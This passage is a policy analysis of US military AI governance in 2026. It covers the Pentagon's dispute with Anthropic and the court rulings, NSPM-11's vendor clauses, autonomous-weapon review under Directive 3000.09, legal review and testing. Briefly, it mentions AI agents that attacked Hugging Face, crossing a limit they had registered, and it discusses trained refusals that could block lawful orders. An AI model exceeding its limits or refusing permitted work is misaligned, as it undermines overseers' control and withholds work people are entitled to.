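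In January 2026 the Pentagon extended the demand to its AI contracts generally, ordering that they allow "any lawful use". Anthropic still refused to drop the two bans. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (reported by WFMD, a Maryland radio station). The dispute was over whether a supplier could forbid uses that both sides said they didn't want.

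Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. According to NDTV Profit, he argued that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that today's leading AI systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

His second limit, like the drone clause, is somewhat vague. An operator-supervised weapon counts as autonomous under Directive 3000.09, but many people would not call it "fully" autonomous, so it is unclear whether the ban would have covered Claude in a system like Patriot's automatic mode. Using the directive's definitions in the contract would have settled this, whichever side prevailed on the principle.

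On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on social media that they would cut Anthropic off. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

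### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It challenged one in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which issued a provisional injunction in March. The court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* described the dispute as one over whether the Pentagon or a private company decides which functions an AI tool can safely perform.

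The final ruling, on 27 August, also favoured Anthropic. By then the government had produced the record meant to justify its actions, which the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called "slim". The statute in that case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Judge Rita Lin held that a company enforcing contractual limits in good faith was not an adversary. She also found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

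The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that in April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war.

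On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which is broader than the statute in the California case. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks.

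The company's motives didn't matter under this reading. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work that the Pentagon believed the contract allowed, and the majority thought this fear reasonable. The fear concerns authority as well as security, because a supplier that trains a limit into a model enforces its own interpretation of the contract when the model is used, before any court or official can consider who is right.

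The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments too. It accepted that no milder measure would be enough, partly because checking Claude's uses system by system would be slow, costly and uncertain. It found that the government could act first and hear the company's objections afterwards. It found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety.

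Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words beside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful limits it disliked. National Law Review advised contractors that, under the majority's reading, a software company could count as a risk if it can cut off a customer for non-payment or push an update.

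The warning is fair, since many commercial suppliers fit that description. But the decision settles only what the secretary may do under one statute. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for use in a weapon, or whether a supplier's limits make accidents less likely. The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, because the two statutes are worded differently.

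On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively reaches every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, which is some evidence for that prediction but a small sample.

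The Pentagon had not softened its position by 20 November, when its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk because its terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the remarks). These bans are much wider than the two Anthropic says it held out for. Michael may have meant the company's ordinary terms of service, or he may read the two limits broadly. A soldier could hardly be expected to know what the disputed terms allow when even the parties describe them so differently.

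### NSPM-11 and its vendor clauses

NSPM-11, which Trump signed in June while both cases were under way, deals with the same problem through contracts. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption means removing barriers and getting the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". Adaptation means fitting commercial and open-source systems to military work, or building systems in-house where security or the mission rules those out. Assurance covers reliability, testing and control over suppliers. Under accountability, agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders must ensure that their people respect privacy and civil liberties.

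The memorandum replaces a Biden-era one that the administration blamed for dependence on single vendors. It orders the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and submit standard test methods. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service.

The vendor clause is part of the assurance pillar. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The grammar leaves unclear whether approval could excuse all of these actions or only modification. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House summary issued with the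 memorandum, applies "without prior approval" to disabling and degrading as well.

The word "capability" means that a supplier's promise wouldn't satisfy the clause, because a supplier that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off whatever it has agreed. To comply literally, the government would need to run the model on machines it controls, or find some other way to remove the supplier's ability to switch it off. The memorandum doesn't define "prevent use", so it's unclear whether the phrase covers a model that its supplier has trained to refuse a task. After its fight with Anthropic, the Pentagon would presumably think it does.

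As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. A single refusal or unauthorised update would probably not meet that standard.

An agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year where national security requires it, such as for an operational imperative or testing. The agency must then reduce the risks and watch the supplier more closely, and its head must personally report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. A military unit can thus keep a tool it can't yet replace, but it would be relying on a company that its own government had judged untrustworthy.

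### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the government is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but nobody outside a company can vote out its chief executive. If a use is lawful and elected leaders want it, a supplier's veto lets a private company set military policy. Anthropic's limits may appeal to people who dislike this administration, but another supplier might refuse to let the military use its model to protect civilians or to help an ally its owner disliked.

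Vendor control over lawful military uses also raises a practical concern, which Thayer (2026) calls "operational uncertainty" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. A unit that has planned around a model must be able to rely on it not to refuse halfway through an attack. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. If each company had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer combining several models would have to know all eight lists.

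Anthropic's best argument is that a developer may learn that its model is unreliable for some purpose before any buyer does, because it sees how the model fails in training, in its own tests and with other customers. Requiring a use to be lawful doesn't solve this problem, since a use can be lawful in general but reckless with a particular model. In 1991, Patriot specialists knew that long running times made the radar less accurate, and 28 soldiers died because that knowledge didn't change what operators did.

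A supplier's refusal is also one of the few checks that doesn't depend on the chain of command. Other outside checks may be weakening. In November Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, according to a news item alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. The directive doesn't forbid contractors from answering Congress, but it may make some hesitate.

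A developer's knowledge of its model's flaws supports a duty to warn better than it supports a veto. If Anthropic knows that Claude can't tell an ambulance from a lorry, it can give the Pentagon the evidence and let it decide. A veto is more useful when officials might ignore the warning, which is a reasonable worry because nobody acted on the Patriot test results. A perfectly reliable model would make mass surveillance easier, so the ban on it rests on a judgement about what governments should do with a working tool, and a developer has no special expertise in that.

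A supplier's refusal is also a weak check when the buyer has other suppliers. A limit that only one company insists on lasts until the Pentagon switches to another, and the companies most willing to accept the Pentagon's terms get the work. CNA reports Anthropic's claim that the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other suppliers will have noticed.

The government has the better claim to decide which lawful uses of a model to pursue, and a contract can leave that decision to the Pentagon. It can also require the supplier to disclose known faults and an official to answer those warnings in writing, because the supplier has the better claim to be heard on whether its model can do the job. An "any lawful use" clause gives the Pentagon the decision but doesn't require the disclosure or the written answer.

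### Who can withdraw a faulty model

These arrangements have different effects on the ways a system can exceed its authority. An "any lawful use" term makes unapproved use easier, because the contract no longer stops a unit from using a planning tool to pick targets, which leaves only orders and reviews to prevent it. A trained refusal might stop some of those uses even if nobody remembered the rule. But it can also block a lawful order, like the drone boundary that someone drew too tightly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also show that a model can register a limit and still cross it.

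NSPM-11 also requires approval for material changes to a model, which should keep the model in the field closer to the one that testers examined. If a supplier can change a model overnight, a drone that passed its tests on Monday may label vehicles differently on Tuesday, and its operators won't know.

The same rule can delay a repair. Suppose a supplier learns on a Friday night, from another customer, that its latest model often mistakes ambulances for lorries. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, it could restore the previous version for everyone within an hour, but under NSPM-11 it would need the government's approval first. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* treats the loss of the supplier's power to pull a model as the memorandum's most striking provision. The memorandum requires systems to be "controllable", so that they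 can be monitored and it is possible to "take corrective action as needed". It doesn't name anyone who may take that action, so the supplier may not know whose approval to seek that night.

The September instruction helps only a little. It requires suppliers to report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities by a deadline that the chief information officer sets. "Vulnerabilities" ordinarily means security flaws, so the requirement may not cover a model that confuses two kinds of vehicle. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which might close the gap if it passes and covers faults of this kind.

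A country that holds the servers may still depend on the supplier to fix the software. On 27 November Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that supports battlefield decisions and helps identify targets. Its defence minister said Poland would "hold all the tools and all the keys", and that its armed forces would keep every server and all the data. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about Palantir, points out that nobody independent has checked the claim, and that the location of the servers doesn't show who writes and updates the software. Poland could presumably switch Maven off if it found a fault in the targeting software, but it might need Palantir to fix the fault and would have to work without Maven in the meantime.

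The American government can be slow to remove a model even when it wants to. Hegseth found an "urgent national security interest" in excluding Anthropic immediately, yet the order to clear its products from Pentagon systems allowed 180 days. National Law Review describes contractors who were unsure whether the ban covered an accounting tool or a third-party program with Claude inside it. The 180 days isn't a fair estimate of how long an emergency withdrawal would take, because replacing a supplier everywhere is a far bigger job than returning one weapon to last month's version. But an office that doesn't know which of its systems contain a model can't withdraw it quickly from all of them.

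A contract could deal with most of this in a few lines. It could require the supplier to report within hours any fault that might cause an unintended engagement, name a duty officer who can suspend the model at any time, and keep the last approved version installed and ready. Such terms would fit NSPM-11 because the supplier would have no power to switch anything off. They would also need to cover what a unit does if the duty officer suspends its model mid-mission, because soldiers relying on a faulty system may be in more danger for a few minutes without it.

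## Legal and policy review before a weapon is fielded

A supply contract doesn't authorize an armed force to use what it buys. In the United States, lawyers must first examine whether a new weapon is lawful, and Directive 3000.09 also requires senior Pentagon officials to approve some autonomous weapons.

NSPM-11 ordered a rewrite of the directive by 3 September 2026. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the Pentagon must then review the directive every year and ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules.

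The Pentagon could rewrite the policy without publishing the change. In April it revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, and the public learned of the revision only in June, through a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If the yearly reviews happen, the policy should keep up with the technology better than the 2012 directive did over its ten years. But the rules could change between a weapon's first and second approvals, which may be more than a year apart.

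### What the directive covers

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, unexploded munitions, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or any system that is not a weapon. An unarmed drone that finds targets for someone else to hit is therefore exempt. If a unit straps an explosive to that drone, the directive applies.

Every other autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must meet the directive's general standards, whether or not it uses AI. These standards require realistic tests, a legal review, controls that trained operators can understand, and a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon also needs two rounds of approval from senior officials, unless it qualifies for an exemption.

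When a weapon needs approval, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give it before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group from the Pentagon's legal, testing, AI and Joint Staff offices supports these officials, and services can ask it whether a weapon needs approval. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense in 2023 thought the group and a new flow chart made the process easier to follow, although the policy document had grown from 15 pages to 24.

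The exemptions cover four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against equipment such as missiles in sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

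An exempt weapon must still meet the general standards. The Pentagon's purchasing guidance is also supposed to require officials to record why the weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, so a later investigator at least has a document to look for.

The definition of "fielding" closes part of the gap that the September software instruction left for prototypes. It covers every purchasing route, including prototyping, so a unit can't avoid the second approval by taking a prototype to war. The first approval is easier to miss because, outside the largest programmes, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, and a hurried prototype may never clearly go through that stage. Senior officials might then not see the drone until it has been built and a commander is asking for it.

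### Four systems under the directive

A missile that steers itself to an enemy tank selected by the pilot is semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior approval. This is true even if its seeker finds the tank only after launch, provided the pilot's tactics and procedures maximize the likelihood that only the selected tank is in view when the seeker switches on. Keeping the missile to that target therefore depends more on the pilot's training than on the missile. In 2003, a Patriot interceptor searching for a ballistic missile found an F/A-18 instead, which shows how much can depend on what the seeker detects first.

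A missile with a mode for choosing its own targets loses its exemption from senior review only if the Pentagon intends to use that mode. A drone like Anduril's Altius could therefore avoid review if policy required an operator to approve each attack, even with software for autonomous attacks installed. The directive requires commanders to get new approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover, but a commander under pressure can disobey that order more easily than bypass a technical lock.

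A radar-guided gun shoots down missiles heading for a warship while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. The gun is autonomous because nobody selects each missile, but it doesn't need senior approval because it falls under the exemption for defending crewed ships. It would need approval if the navy removed the sailor's ability to stop it or used it to attack another ship. It is less clear whether the gun would be exempt when firing at a speedboat full of armed men. The exemption covers "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, and the boat is equipment, but the gun would in practice be shooting at the crew.

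Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the same group of exemptions today. An operator could stop it, its intended targets were missiles, and it defended bases against attacks that left very little time to respond. So the three senior officials would probably not have to approve the kind of weapon involved in the best-documented friendly-fire accidents. The exemption depends on what the weapon defends and what it is meant to shoot at, but Patriot's accidents happened largely because friendly aircraft were also in the sky. Only the senior review, which such weapons skip, explicitly covers risks to "non-targets".

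A **loitering munition** is a drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target. The drone in the valley becomes one if it carries its own warhead and picks out individual vehicles. It then needs both rounds of approval, because it is autonomous and used to attack. It needs them even if an operator watches it and can call off an attack, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence.

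The directive requires two reviews for a drone that can hit a single target. It doesn't apply to a program that ranks vehicles as targets for a headquarters, even if the program recommends a thousand of them, because the program fires nothing and is not a weapon system.

### What the senior officials must see

The officials would first check the valley drone's design. They must verify that it can complete attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that it will otherwise stop or go back to an operator for instructions. The service would have to explain how the map boundary and timer work, and what the drone does if it is in the middle of a dive at three o'clock. The design and the plan for using the drone must also account for risks to non-targets. The service could explain how the software distinguishes an ambulance from a lorry, or why the service expects no ambulances in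 the valley.

The officials must also see plans for testing, protection against tampering and hacking, and a preliminary legal review. Because the drone uses AI, they also need to see plans for meeting the Pentagon's ethical principles. One of these principles requires the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Before fielding the drone, the service must go beyond plans and test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it. It must also show that engineers can reprogram the drone fast enough to correct bad behaviour, and that operators understand its limits and can see what state it is in. The last requirement might have helped the officer in 2003 who, by Hawley's account, didn't realise that the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode.

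The officials must also confirm that someone will monitor the drone for changes in its surroundings, its data and its use. This requirement is the directive's best protection against unapproved use. A monitor who knew that officials had approved the drone for use in a valley could object when a unit prepared to use it in a town.

The directive sets no pass mark for these questions, though a service that answered them all honestly would know a great deal about its weapon. It requires "sufficient" confidence and risk reduced to "acceptable levels", and leaves the research under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without such a threshold, one set of officials might accept a drone that mislabels one vehicle in a hundred and their successors might reject it, without either group violating the directive.

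The review is also internal. It constrains the military services more than the defense secretary, who outranks the reviewers, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish which weapons passed or failed, so outsiders can judge the review's questions but not how strictly officials apply them.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

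Pentagon statements often suggest that policy requires a person to approve every attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a claim that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

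The directive contains no such rule, and the phrase "in the loop" doesn't appear in it. It explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved. The officials may be describing current practice accurately, if the Pentagon uses its autonomous weapons sparingly, but the Pentagon can change that practice without amending the directive.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine uses "in the loop" for systems in which a human initiates the action. Someone could defend these statements with a broader definition, under which a commander who decides to launch a drone is "in the loop" even if the drone picks its targets an hour later. But that definition would cover every weapon that a person switches on. The version of the doctrine revised in April discusses a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and, as NDTV reported, says that the speed of future wars may require completely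 autonomous ones.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is a looser standard. The Congressional Research Service's primer explains that it requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who knows that a valley is empty of civilians and limits a drone to half an hour there may exercise much more judgment, without seeing a single vehicle, than an operator who approves each shot within five seconds on the basis of a label.

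Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that handles requests for senior review, told reporters that the 2023 version was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also found that the update clarified the policy without changing it much, but she saw that as a strength.

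Defenders of the wording usually argue, correctly, that different weapons need different kinds of judgment. If a sailor had to approve every shot, a ship's gun might fire too late to stop a missile that is seconds away, whereas a drone hunting lorries can often wait for a person to decide.

If one rule cannot suit every weapon, the Pentagon could write several. It could allow supervised guns to fire at missiles without approval for each shot, require an operator to confirm each vehicle as a target in areas where civilians live, and forbid any weapon to select individual people by itself. The exemptions already distinguish defence from attack and equipment from people. Human Rights Watch is right that the word "appropriate" leaves too much open, even if one shares the Pentagon's view that some autonomous weapons are acceptable.

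If a purchasing office copies the directive's wording into a contract, the contract will be vague too, with a clause much like the one about "appropriate operator involvement".

### Whether targeting software should count as a weapon

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents to support battle management and targeting. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". If these agents only make recommendations, Directive 3000.09 does not cover them. Just Security calls disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap in the Pentagon's push for AI, and favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

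The case for treating targeting software as a weapon is that its output can determine who dies. If it labels an ambulance as a lorry and an operator accepts the label, the result is the same as if the drone had made the mistake itself. The present line between targeting software and weapons also rewards suppliers for splitting a system into separate products. Suppose an agent chooses a vehicle and sends its position to a drone, which flies there and strikes. Together they select and engage a target without an operator, although the agent fires nothing and the drone only attacks the target it receives. They would face the senior review if sold as one product, but a supplier that sold them separately might argue that neither needs it.

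The definitions may already be broad enough to defeat that argument. The Pentagon's dictionary describes a weapon system as a weapon combined with the related equipment and services it needs to work independently. If the drone can't find a target without the agent, the agent is arguably part of the weapon system. But a military service that wants to avoid a review has an incentive to read the definition more narrowly, so it would be better to state in the directive that such an agent is part of the weapon system.

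One argument against extending the directive's review to software that recommends targets is that it would be hard to know where to stop. Headquarters also choose targets with maps, databases, weather forecasts and spreadsheets, and three senior officials can't approve every new version of each. Another is that a person can still refuse a recommendation, but can't stop a missile that has been launched. The directive's questions about timers, boundaries and deactivation also don't suit software whose main danger is that a tired officer will believe a false output.

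Other rules may suit such software better. According to LawAI, the defence law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses. That assessment could include how often a model recommends the wrong target and whether its display shows the officer any uncertainty about the recommendation. It would be most useful if someone had the power to withhold a model that performed badly.

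A sensible update would base the level of review on how the software's output is used. If the output can reach a weapon without a person choosing the target, the software and the weapon should go through the senior review together. If a person does choose, the software needs its own tests and a named official to approve it, but probably not the senior review, which takes the time of three very busy Pentagon officials. Software whose users approve everything it suggests would then escape the senior review, and no definition can settle whether users do that.

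### The weapons review

Legal review is older than the policy on autonomy and covers far more weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it as treaty law. But the Pentagon has had a policy of reviewing weapons since 1974, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

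Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, lawyers ask whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class specifically banned by law, such as blinding lasers. They may also advise on restrictions that would keep its use lawful. For autonomous weapons, the directive also requires them to consider all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

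The valley drone would pass most of this easily. Its warhead is an ordinary explosive, and no treaty bans loitering munitions as a class. The harder question is whether it is indiscriminate, meaning that its users can't direct it at a military target. Suppose its software recognises lorries reliably but can't tell an army lorry from a baker's. A lawyer could still find it lawful, because commanders can use it in places where only the army drives, and would then recommend restricting it to such places. Like a restriction in a contract, that restriction would have no effect in the field until it became an order or a setting on the drone.

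A weapons review normally covers the weapon, not each attack. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can use it to murder a prisoner. The commander has to judge whether the target of a particular attack is military and whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive. Autonomy blurs this division because the drone's software does part of the commander's job when it classifies vehicles as military. The lawyers therefore have to assess, months ahead and in general terms, a judgment that the law expects someone to make on the spot. They need to know how often the software is wrong, in what conditions, and what the commander will know when launching the drone, and test results can answer some of these questions.

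Article 36 may also cover things that the American policy on autonomy doesn't. Its phrase "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon system", and a program that chooses most of an army's targets is arguably a means of warfare. A state that took this view would have its lawyers review the program even though the program can't fire a weapon.

### When a change calls for a new review

Lawyers can review a rifle once and expect it to behave the same way for decades. A weapon that runs on an AI model may get new software every month, and one that kept learning in the field would differ from anything the lawyers had reviewed. Freezing the model between updates prevents it from changing in the field and allows each version to be tested, but lawyers still have to decide which versions they need to review.

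Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, because the enemy will adapt. But it also requires the weapon to go through both rounds of senior approval again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those that officials approved. Reprogramming is meant to change how the weapon behaves, and the more it does so, the likelier it is to trigger a review that officials cannot finish quickly.

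Correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen clearly needs no new approval, while adding buses to the drone's targets or moving it from an empty valley to a town clearly does. Other changes are harder to judge. Suppose the software classifies an object as a lorry when it is 90 per cent confident, and an engineer lowers the threshold to 70 per cent so that the drone will miss fewer lorries in fog. The drone's targets and mission are the same on paper, but it may now hit many more things that are not lorries.

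The directive gives no method for measuring a substantial difference. The service that owns the weapon will usually make the first judgment, since it submits the request, and it has an interest in deciding that the change is small. Many small changes can also add up to a different weapon, even if none of them is substantial.

The service could expose gradual drift by comparing each new version with the one that officials last approved, rather than with last month's version. It could also run every version on the same set of recorded scenes, including many with ambulances, and reopen the review if errors exceeded an agreed limit. A fixed set of scenes would miss dangers that nobody had thought to record, so this check could only supplement the fresh testing that the directive already requires after changes.

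On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down or disable drones, which puts more weight on speed. ExecutiveGov reported that, under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Ten days is probably enough for a jammer or a net, but it may be too little for an interceptor that uses AI to tell hostile drones from other aircraft. However, the ten days start only when the lawyers have the information, so a firm lawyer could still insist on seeing the test results first.

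The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". This prevents wasteful duplication across four services, but people often need a review to find out whether a change has created a new risk. For the confidence figure in the drone's software, they would find out by testing, but under this rule they might need the answer before they could justify the test. Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had reissued the memo, so some details of the first version may have changed.

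### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of Directive 3000.09 into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive but needs Congress to change a law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the committee's draft, which largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft also draws on the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June. The Republican majority accepted the text, so the idea had some support in both parties.

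The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Liang points out has lacked a clear definition, but makes it more specific. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, have fail-safes that allow manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

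The supervision rule's effect would depend on how people read it. Under the directive, the three officials may approve a drone that finds and attacks targets with nobody watching. If the draft means that an operator must be able to follow the drone throughout, it would rule out a drone that keeps attacking after the enemy jams its radio. That drone would still comply if the draft requires only that it carry equipment for supervision. The first reading would prevent some attacks on ambulances, but it would also give the enemy an easy way to stop the drone. If Congress chooses that reading, it should do so openly.

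The record-keeping rule is the most useful part for accident investigators, because they would no longer depend on the contract for evidence of how the software chose its target. "Logic" is harder to record than data, because even a complete record of a model's calculation may not explain its choice. Investigators could still tell from the record whether the software had made a mistake or the operator had overruled a correct label, and that evidence could be used to punish or clear people.

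The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because they give warning without the harm of an accident. The Army might have taken Patriot's rumoured close calls of 1991 more seriously if it had kept written reports of them in one place and someone had read them.

According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would essentially ban the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This ban is weaker than it looks because its strictness depends on how people interpret "appropriate". The ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon is much firmer, although the draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational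 testing office to confirm that weapons work as expected, in a year when the Pentagon proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. It tells the department to update its own directive and lists many of the same issues to consider, in less detail. It does contain something like the repository. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to operation. The programme covers AI systems across the department, so it might pick up faults in targeting software, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. The two chambers seem closest to agreement on collecting reports of problems and furthest apart on what a weapon must be able to do.

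The House passed its bill on 22 July. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to open debate had failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats voted against it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action against Iran and the bill's overall cost, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support the AI provisions have.

The bill still had no final text in early December. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that the leaders of the two armed services committees were negotiating one, with few working days left. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) names spending and Iran as the hardest points to settle before then. If the bill lapses, the new Congress will have to start again, and the Pentagon could finish rewriting the directive first.

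## What testing can and cannot show

The lawyers and officials who review a weapon and the commanders who decide where to use it rely heavily on test results. A test can show that a drone hit nine lorries out of ten on a particular day, but testers have to infer from a limited number of trials how often it will attack an ambulance next year.

### Four rounds of testing

The supplier tests the drone first, on its own premises and to its own plan. The contract determines whether the government sees the results.

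In developmental testing, the programme office and its engineers check whether the drone meets its specification, for example by cutting the radio link to see whether it holds fire. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees this stage for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the drone in conditions as close as possible to those of a war. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, describes the aim as finding out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specifications. A drone could pass every engineering test and still fail an operational test because tired soldiers misread its screen. The military services run these tests, and the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E)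 approves the plans for the largest programmes and others it chooses to oversee. It then reports on the results to the defense secretary and Congress.

Once a drone is in service, the military branch that owns it is supposed to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. DOT&E sets standards for the data that programmes collect at this stage.

A programme normally pays for its own tests, so its manager can save money by testing less. DOT&E rejected two test documents in fiscal 2025, both because there were too few resources to check that simulations matched reality, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

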